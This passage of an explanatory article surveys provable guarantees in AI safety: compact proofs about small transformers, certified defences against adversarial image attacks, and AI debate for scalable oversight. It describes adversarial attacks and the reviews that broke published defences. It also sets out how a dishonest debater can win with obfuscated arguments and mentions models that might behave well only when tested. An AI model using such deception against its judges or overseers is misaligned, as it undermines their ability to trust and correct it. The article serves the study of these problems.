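| Direct path simplified, with a crude error limit | 0.0003% | about 2²¹ |

The cubic proof relies on attention's output being close to a weighted average of contributions from the separate inputs, so C doesn't have to check every mixture. The team proved that a network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. Each of these contains at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations, and C uses the worst-case order for each. This takes about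 34 million operations, compared with 140 trillion for brute force.

The saving lowers the guaranteed accuracy by almost five percentage points, because one failure among the simpler sequences makes C count every sequence that depends on it as a failure. For an average network, the cubic proof guarantees nothing about roughly 790,000 sequences, although the network gets only about 13,000 wrong. People who worry about rare disasters would want to know which sequences those are. Gross told Filan that because C works through the inputs group by group, it is easy to give some groups more weight or to ask for a guarantee that no input fails, but the resulting bounds may be much worse.

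A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three values. It uses the fact that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last. C can therefore treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the most harmful member is present. If the next-largest number is too close to the largest, C counts the sequence as a mistake.

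About half of the 70.2% comes from an averaging trick. Suppose a quantity is the sum of y and −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but if C finds the lowest value of each part separately, it gets 0 + (−10) = −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. Moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case avoids this. The trick helps when somebody knows which parts of the network barely vary with which inputs, which is a modest but real form of understanding.

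The remaining strategies in the table simplify the network's internal matrices. One matrix holds the attention scores, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. Its rows are nearly identical, rising steadily from left to right, and this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. C can therefore calculate with the main pattern alone and bound the rest. The same approach works for the direct path, which carries the last number past the attention step and has little effect on the answer. But with a crude bound on the error in the direct path, the proof covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These strategies don't save operations at this size, and would do so only in networks with larger matrices.

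### Errors that might add up

Gross and colleagues name "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables of weights. After the team removed the main patterns from each, the remainders looked like random noise. In the network they examined most closely, the product of the four remainders changed the scores within any row by less than 1.85 relative to one another.

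To find that figure, C has to multiply the tables, which is the work the proof is meant to avoid. Otherwise, its limit has to cover the case where the errors line up. C gets a limit of 10.7 by applying a standard measure of size to the product of the four tables, and 43 by applying it to the tables separately. Two methods that need only about as many operations as there are weights give limits of 97 and 2,732.

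These limits greatly affect what C can prove. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the true error is equivalent to a difference of roughly a quarter between numbers. With a limit of 97, C must allow for the network confusing numbers up to about 14 apart. Only about 40% of sequences have a largest number that exceeds the others by that much. The strategy using this limit proves an accuracy of 29% for the same network.

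Simple addition shows the general problem. If 10,000 errors of size 0.001 all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If their signs are independent and random, the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. A worst-case proof has to use 10 as its bound unless it shows that the errors partly cancel. If the errors are noise, there may be no shorter way to show this than computing the sum. In a deep network, each layer also takes the previous layer's output as input, so the overestimates can multiply. If every layer made the bound a hundred times too large, it would be a million times too large after three layers.

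ARC's alternative is to assume independence and accept that the answer may be wrong. Gross's team found an example of this risk when they compared the noise in one of their networks with random numbers. The real errors were about four standard deviations worse. They thought this was probably because training had put most of its weight on inputs with a large maximum. Gross would like to combine the two approaches, using proofs for the structured parts of a network and default assumptions for the rest.

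### Longer inputs and harder tasks

The method scales well to longer inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic strategy proves an average accuracy of 88.4% for these networks in under two minutes, compared with 94.1% for 5 numbers and 91.4% for 10.

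More complicated networks are harder to write compact proofs about. The networks that pick the largest number lack the layers that hold most of a typical language model's weights. Neurons in those layers replace negative values with zero or apply a smoother version of that step. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with a layer of 512 neurons that replace negative values with exactly zero. These networks add two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers knew what went into the neurons and what came out, but had confirmed the connection only by trying every input.

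Yip and colleagues found that each neuron calculates roughly the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The sum of these areas approximates an integral that gives the right answer. The team used this explanation to bound the approximation error without running the network on every pair of numbers. The proved bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70. A bound below 1 is non-vacuous, so the proof succeeded, but the actual errors were only 0.03 to 0.05. Some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and their neighbours have too few, so the errors partly cancel, but the team had no computationally efficient way to prove by how much.

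Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks receive two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and wrote a program that uses it to build an idealised version of each network. The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it once establishes how it performs on all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Where the right answer's lead in the idealised network is too large for these differences to erase, the real network must also give the right answer.

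Across 100 networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and proved nothing for about half. The team also tried to build a proof from one of the earlier explanations, but the resulting lower bound on accuracy was 0% every time.

Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying to write the proofs and failing. When they looked at the networks for which their proof had failed, they found that many had learned something that didn't fit the explanation. For the 55% of networks with no known departures from the explanation, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%.

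### Does a short proof show understanding?

Gross and colleagues propose proof length as a measure of how far an explanation compresses what a network does. Someone who understands a network can skip most of the checking, which shortens the proof. If the explanation is wrong, the proof will be long or the bound weak, but the bound will still hold.

This would be especially useful if AI systems wrote the explanations. OpenAI once had one of its models label the neurons of another, and Gross told Filan that it was hard to know how far to trust the labels. A system that people reward for convincing explanations may learn to produce convincing nonsense, but it can't produce a short proof of a tight bound just by being persuasive. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Gross says the motivation is that people would need some way to trust a system that produces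 explanations automatically.

The experiments give the idea some support. In the largest-number networks, strategies that explained more of the network generally had shorter proofs. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single rising pattern. The work on rearrangements offers stronger evidence. The earlier team had tested its explanation by the common method of altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. So these tests could not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one, whereas a tight bound strongly supported the new explanation where it applied.

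A poor bound is much harder to interpret. The earlier explanation included some correct observations and still scored 0%. Wu and colleagues warn that their bound may have been looser than necessary, because turning an informal explanation into a rigorous bound is itself an informal step. The averaging trick, for example, doubled the proved accuracy but added little understanding of the network. The score therefore depends partly on the skill of the person writing the proof. Someone who believed only what had been proved would learn nothing from a score of zero, and could easily mistake it for a refutation of the explanation.

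The measure also consists of two numbers, length and tightness, and improving one usually worsens the other. Across all the strategies, those that used the most understanding tended to prove the loosest bounds, because a more compressed description leaves more out. One explanation is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on both. A good score also doesn't mean that anyone has learned anything from the proof. Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs about the largest-number networks led to no qualitatively new insights.

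Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) were more positive. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and accuracy, and judged compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Their assessment isn't fully independent, since Jaburi had worked on the proofs about rearrangements.

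### Prospects for larger networks

Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can scale. They argue that difficulties with proofs come from difficulties with understanding, so proofs should improve as interpretability does. The attention scores are a problem for this argument. The team knew that one simple pattern accounted for almost everything in the table of attention scores, but the bound still collapsed when they tried to avoid multiplying the tables out. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up. If so, better interpretability will not be enough, at least for worst-case guarantees.

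Gross described projects that try to get around this by training the network further, so that the useless noise shrinks enough to make proofs possible. This is harder when the noise in one calculation comes from something useful the network does elsewhere. In that case, he would like to rearrange the network so that whatever happens to work on average works systematically instead. He told Filan that he had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle.

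By March 2025 Gross was about four weeks into a project on small language models. It used a crosscoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. One could then prove a theorem by checking features and pairs of features instead of every piece of text. The theorem would put an upper bound on the model's average error in predicting text. That would leave a wide specification gap, because a model can predict text well and still behave badly.

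Gross expected even this bound to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as pieces of text. He planned to drop the steps that track how errors spread through the network and keep the calculation of how strongly pairs of features affect each other. Large values would show where the explanation was missing something and where researchers should look next.

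## Certified and untested defences against adversarial inputs

Gross's team tried to prove how often a whole network gets the right answer. Demanding proof has worked best in protecting image classifiers. Researchers there seek a weaker guarantee, about one image at a time, and they can get it for networks with hundreds of millions of weights.

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a long list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "school bus". An adversarial input is a picture that somebody has altered slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice, to make the classifier mislabel it. Attackers find these changes with a search much like training, except that they adjust the image instead of the weights and try to raise the error.

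A common measure of a change's size is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with those values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 allows someone to change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 of them by about 3% each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern classifiers often get almost nothing right even at a distance of 0.5.

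### Two reviews of published defences

For years, researchers proposed defences and reported that their own attacks had failed to break them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) checked nine such defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine lacked proofs and claimed to resist an attacker who knows the network's weights. Six failed completely and one failed partly, under the conditions set in their own papers. The other two were versions of adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial inputs. The review left out two papers with proofs, so it did not compare proved defences with unproved ones.

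In 2017 almost no papers on defences included adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, and all 13 failed. One defence's developers didn't reply when contacted, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked. Tramèr's team had picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from the result what share of all published defences would fail. Still, all 13 had passed peer review, and almost all had passed adaptive tests that their developers designed.

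Researchers can test their own defence only against the attacks they think of, and a bad defence may survive those as easily as a good one. Such tests are therefore weak evidence when an adversary chooses the input. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

A low error rate also gives less assurance when an attacker can search for the errors. Suppose a classifier errs on one in a million of the images very close to a given photograph. If the image results from random camera noise, the error hardly matters, and a few million trials would be enough to estimate how common it is. But an attacker who finds a misclassified image can submit it every time, which raises the error rate from one in a million to 100%. Only a worst-case guarantee rules this out, so proof is more valuable here than in most of engineering.

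### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that comes with such a guarantee. To classify an image x:

1. Make many copies of x and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on each noisy copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label, A.
4. Use the counts to calculate a radius R. No change to x with an ℓ2 size below R can alter g's answer.

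Cohen's team did not invent the method, but they proved the largest radius that the counts alone can justify:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the label A, and pB is the probability of the runner-up label. A random draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

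If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker cannot alter g's answer with any change to the input smaller than R.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Suppose an attacker moves the image a distance d, and all we know about f is that it labels 90% of the noisy copies of the original image A. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier consistent with this fact would give A least often after the move. The worst case is a classifier that splits the space of images along a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's move and 0.64 from the original image. For this classifier, the share of copies labelled A falls to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. The share is about 75% at d = 0.3 and 50% at d = 0.64. Every other f consistent with the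 90% figure gives A at least as often, so A keeps its majority after any move shorter than 0.64. The flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond that distance, so nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f.

This theorem assumes nothing about the network, so its proof doesn't have to follow errors through the network's parts, as compact proofs do at the expense of weak bounds. The noise also turns a worst-case question into one that sampling can answer. The defender adds it after the attacker picks the image, so the attacker can't arrange for the random copies to be misleading.

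Because the method relies on sampling, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Cohen's team used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a cautious lower limit for pA. The procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of giving a radius that was too large, and it gave no answer if the limit for pA was not above one half. The certificate for a particular image therefore combines a theorem with a measurement, but the defender chooses the permitted chance of error and can lower it by taking more samples.

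### Certified accuracy since 2019

Researchers score these methods by certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. The usual hard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. In 2019 Cohen's team reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with a classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. Until then, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on ImageNet.

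In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the previous best. They used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise, to clean up each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary off-the-shelf classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so they needed no new proof, and any network that copes better with noise will give better certificates without one.

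Two papers build on this. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier on images that the diffusion model denoised especially badly. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose the noise level for each image. It proves that the guarantee still holds if the chosen level is constant near the image, and formalises its proofs in Lean.

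In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. If the winning label's lead is large enough, no small change to the image can erase it. The standard way to bound a network's sensitivity is to multiply the bounds of its layers, but in a deep network the product can be too large to be useful. They use only layers with a bound of 1, so the product is also 1. Certifying a prediction then takes a single run of the network and involves no sampling, so there is no sampling error. Their largest network has about 2 billion weights.

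The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | – | 22.4% (41.0%) |

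The highest figures come from a test on only 100 images, so the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, and the lead over the 2022 result at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The method that needs no sampling scores far lower, although the best earlier network of its kind in the team's comparison reached only 14.2% at radius 1.0. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (May 2026) still found that diffusion-based smoothing did better on ImageNet than its own, faster method. As of 2026, the best methods certify around 70% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, up from about half in 2019.

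### What a certificate leaves out

These certificates cover small numerical changes, but people care about changes in meaning, which is another instance of the specification gap. Rotating a photograph of a bus by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel value, so the result usually lies far outside the certified radius, even though it clearly shows the same bus. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotations, shifts and some other transformations, as *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) recounts, but somebody has to describe each kind of change mathematically before a theorem can cover it.

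A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with 75% probability. Every image would get a certificate, but the classifier would be useless. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may protect the wrong answer. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers know the correct labels of their test images, but users don't know the correct labels for the images they submit. Cullen's team worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions, which seems a reasonable fear.

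Certification also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. When Sun's team ran the 2022 method on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 74.4%, but it certified no images at radius 2. Doubling the noise let it certify 24% at that radius but lowered accuracy to 56%. The team's own method, which varies the noise, certified 17% at radius 2 and kept accuracy at 74%, but did slightly worse than the fixed σ = 0.5 at the smaller radii.

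Some of this loss may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a theorem about data in which many weak clues, averaged together, identify the right label very reliably. An attacker can disturb all the clues slightly at once, so a robust classifier has to ignore them and is less accurate on ordinary inputs. The theorem shows that such data can exist but does not establish that photographs are like this.

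Certification also takes a lot of computing. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while an uncertified prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. Certification usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), which replaces most of these runs with a formula and is up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the formula treats part of the network as linear near the image, so its certificates are only as trustworthy as that approximation. According to *Contract And Conquer* (2026), real systems use computationally demanding provable defences only selectively, because speed and performance often matter more to the people running them.

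### The case for adversarial training

Adversarial training does not certify that a network is robust. For each training image, it searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. This search is not guaranteed to find the worst change.

In the 2018 review, the main version of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels, when attackers could change every pixel value by up to about 3%. This result did not contradict the original claims for the defence. The 47% is an upper limit on accuracy under attack, because a better attack could lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because no attack within the radius can reduce it, apart from the small sampling risk.

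Adversarial training has since held up well by the standards of the field. Tramèr's team found that many defences which added something to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. In a May 2026 review of defences, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still counts it as robust in practice. The same review lists serious drawbacks, since the method scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and gives little protection against kinds of change not used in training. It concludes that no defence yet combines scale, proof and practical robustness satisfactorily.

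The evidence for adversarial training is experimental, like the evidence for the defences that failed, but much of it comes from people who were trying to break the method. Cryptographers have no proof that SHA-256 is secure, and they trust it for a similar reason. Someone who accepted only proofs would have to ignore this evidence, and would have no grounds for preferring adversarial training to the 13 defences that failed in 2020.

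### Why proof was worth the trouble

Proof was useful against adversarial inputs partly because the property to be proved is precise. We can state "the label stays the same for every change smaller than R" without defining a bus or harm. This property is narrower than what people want, but it is still useful because attackers do make small changes. Proof also helped because other kinds of evidence are unusually weak when there are attackers, as the two reviews showed.

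The check also takes little computation compared with trying every possibility. Moving each of 1,000 pixel values in a photograph up or down by 3% alone gives 2^1000, or about 10^301, different images within a distance of 1 of the original. Smoothing can cover all of them with 100,000 runs of the network, and because of the theorem, nobody has to understand the network first.

Alignment researchers may also face an adversary, if a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test. But they have no equivalent of the certified radius, because nobody can yet specify numerically which changes in a model's situation should not affect its honesty.

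## AI debate, where theorems and experiments corrected each other

Certifying a classifier requires first writing the property as a formula. AI debate avoids this by leaving the verdict to a person. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge who knows less than either of them decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Researchers now call the problem of supervising AI on such tasks scalable oversight.

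In the simplest version, both systems see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks whichever system gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this claim with a theorem, but said that only experiments could show whether it holds in a particular setting.

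### One path through the tree

An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for "fast", if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Without debaters, such a judge can decide only problems in P, which most complexity theorists believe is a much smaller class.

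Suppose Alice defends "yes" and Bob defends "no". Alice can open with either of two arguments, and Bob has two possible replies to each.

| Alice's argument | Bob's reply | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | yes |
| 1 | b | no |
| 2 | a | yes |
| 2 | b | yes |

The right answer is "yes" if Alice has an argument that survives every reply. Argument 2 survives every reply, so if Alice plays perfectly, she chooses it and wins. The judge hears only one of the four possible debates, but the result of that debate reflects all four because each player has already ruled out the worse options. The judge would still hear only one debate if there were 100 statements with two options for each, which makes about 10^30 possible debates.

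The proof takes only a few lines because any PSPACE problem can be put in the form of a debate. By a textbook result, it can be written as "there is a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement such that…", ending in a check that a fast judge can make.

Counting primes shows how the debaters narrow a dispute. There are 168 primes below 1,000, with 95 below 500 and 73 above. If Alice says there are 170, her counts for the two halves must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half she got wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. But Bob has to know the right count at every stage, and in the theorem he always does because both debaters have unlimited computing power.

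### Six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of the pen strokes, and it was right 59.4% of the time. This network then judged debates between two players who could see the whole picture. One player argued for the true digit, and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name at the start. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six, and the judge then chose between the two digits.

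With six pixels, the honest player won for 88.9% of the pictures, although the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to name its lie in advance, the figures fell to 74.4% for six pixels and 59.7% for four.

So a weak judge can do much better when opposing players choose the evidence. But the players could not lie about a pixel, and they found their moves by a search that consulted the judge network directly. The experiment involved no language and no people. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found lying extremely difficult, but tested this only informally.

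### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported, in *Debate update*, on trials in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, then changed the rules to prevent them. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules made them state explicit claims. Others used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the system when it made a statement and let the opponent question that copy, which had no record of the later debate.

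One tactic, the obfuscated argument, defeated every change. Both debaters know the argument's conclusion is false, so it must contain a flaw, but neither can find it. To build one, a dishonest debater asserts a series of supporting claims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater who built it doesn't know which one.

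Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is thought to be infeasible. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably telling which would amount to factoring the number.

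They doubted that this example would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that sort. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. They mapped out less than half of each of two honest arguments and still found about 30 claims in each, and a single error could undermine the whole argument. If judges rejected every long argument in which a critic suspected a flaw but could not identify it, dishonest critics could defeat true arguments by claiming to suspect one.

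The 2018 theorem is still correct, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048 and find any other flaw, so the problem does not arise. The optimal agents in the power-seeking theorems are the same kind of idealisation. Barnes and Christiano had never expected debaters to be unlimited, but they had hoped that AI systems would have good enough concepts to find their way through a huge argument. They now thought that judges could essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater had the resources to verify. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose written proofs a fast randomised algorithm can check.

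Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that researchers first found this problem in experiments, and that a theoretical model of it was easy to write afterwards. Barnes and Christiano give theory a little more credit, saying that Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The trials showed that people could readily produce such cases in ordinary language, which made the assumption of unlimited computing power much harder to defend.

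### Two theoretical repairs

The first response was to make debaters write everything out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win with not much more computation than it would need to solve the problem alone, and that the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the problem is. A person training a model to draft contracts, for example, would need to check only a fixed number of sentences per contract. They extended the result to human judgements that vary at random and checked the main theorem for that case in Lean.

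*Doubly-efficient debate* requires debaters to produce a complete argument in steps that people could judge. For a large piece of software, that means documenting how and why every part works, whereas the 2018 version let debaters examine only the disputed part. The method therefore applies only where writing out the full argument is practical.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought back the step-by-step narrowing but gave the two sides different jobs:

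1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a small number of subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims. He does not have to find the flaw.
3. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

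Alice gains when Bob's estimates in one round conflict with those from the previous round, or with the human's final verdict, and she predicted the direction of the error. She loses if she predicted the wrong direction.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Under the old rules, Bob had to choose one range to attack, with a one in ten chance of choosing the right one. Now he can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 90% chance of being empty. If a person could check the range Alice picks, and she bet that 90% was too low, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

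The theorem bounds Alice's expected payoff in terms of d, the number of rounds, and ρ (rho), a measure of how fragile the argument is. If she is honest and can answer every subclaim, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost all questions, however powerful Bob is. If she is dishonest, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does can hold her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, she gets at least 1/16 if she is honest, but at most about 1/32 if she is dishonest and right half the time. Training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium therefore makes her answer nearly all questions correctly. The guarantee is only on average, so she could still answer a particular question wrongly.

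What counts as "moderately" depends on q, the number of subclaims in each round. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure nobody could run, because each step needs the right answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes called the technical work impressive but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In June 2026, Irving said the field still had no good solution. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) instead presented efficient protocols that use a single prover and no opponent.

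### Which arguments are stable

The guarantee for an honest prover requires the prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. ρ is roughly the number of separate ways the argument could fail.

Suppose the claim is that most of 12 studies found a drug effective, and 8 did. Reversing any two of the eight would remove the majority. Eight studies make four separate pairs, so ρ = 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, each step is a separate way to fail, so ρ = 100. Mathematical proofs, the evidence mathematicians trust most, are therefore the worst case for this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for less exact evidence.

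If an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat Alice even when she is right, so the protocol becomes less useful. A dishonest Alice gains no advantage from the instability, because the half of the theorem that limits her payoff does not depend on stability.

The first version of the theorem was wrong. Its definition of stability used the conditional probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. Three theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, repaired the proof using the definition above and joined the paper as authors.

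Nobody can prove that arguments in medicine or engineering are stable, so researchers would have to measure their stability. They could start with questions whose answers they know and have language models break each question into subclaims. At each step of the argument, they would look for the groups of subclaims whose failure would overturn the conclusion, then calculate ρ. A low ρ at one step is not enough, because the effect multiplies over the rounds. With five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is about 1 in 4,000 if ρ = 4 and 1 in 1,000,000 if ρ = 10. Payoffs that small could be hard to detect in training. The researchers would also need to test whether the models can answer all the subclaims. An honest prover needs only one stable way to break up the argument, so one unstable breakdown would not show that a question is out of reach.

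The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, raised a related difficulty in *Computational Complexity Theory*, which used the earlier definition. AISI expected most real computations to include at least one unstable point. For example, if the debaters misread the question, good evidence won't make their answer right. The corrected definition is less strict about such points, since adding one claim on which everything depends raises ρ in the drug example only from 4 to 5.

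UK AISI also asks how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, and how to test this for a given topic. If twelve studies reuse the same faulty data, they can all be wrong, and a judge who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

### Experiments with judges

Most recent experiments use language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in the results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Model judges chose it 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

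These judges lacked information that the debaters could quote to them. Irving and colleagues had recommended this design in 2018 as a substitute for debaters who reason better than the judge, since such systems were rare. The substitute is imperfect because obfuscated arguments rely on the difficulty of reasoning and can work even when nobody hides any facts. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with simply asking the judge, in cases where the debaters had no extra information, and found mixed results.

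The first full attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate used multiple-choice questions about long texts and had problems. The researchers blamed a mismatch between the theorem's equilibrium and the way gradient training changes a model, and did not think scale alone explained the failure.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays after a few turns, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. Experiments on these models may therefore miss tactics that stronger debaters would use. He sees theory as a way to study such debaters before they exist, by modeling a system with better heuristics and asking whether a protocol would still work. The history of AI debate research only partly supports him. The 2018 theorem did not account for obfuscation because it assumed debaters far stronger than any real system.

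### An invitation to complexity theorists

UK AISI considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way and has posed many of the gaps as problems for theorists. One problem is to reduce the computation Bob needs or prove that he can't use less. Another is to bring back counterarguments, which the prover-estimator version dropped. The institute also asks whether something like error correction, which lets engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts, could turn unstable arguments into stable ones.

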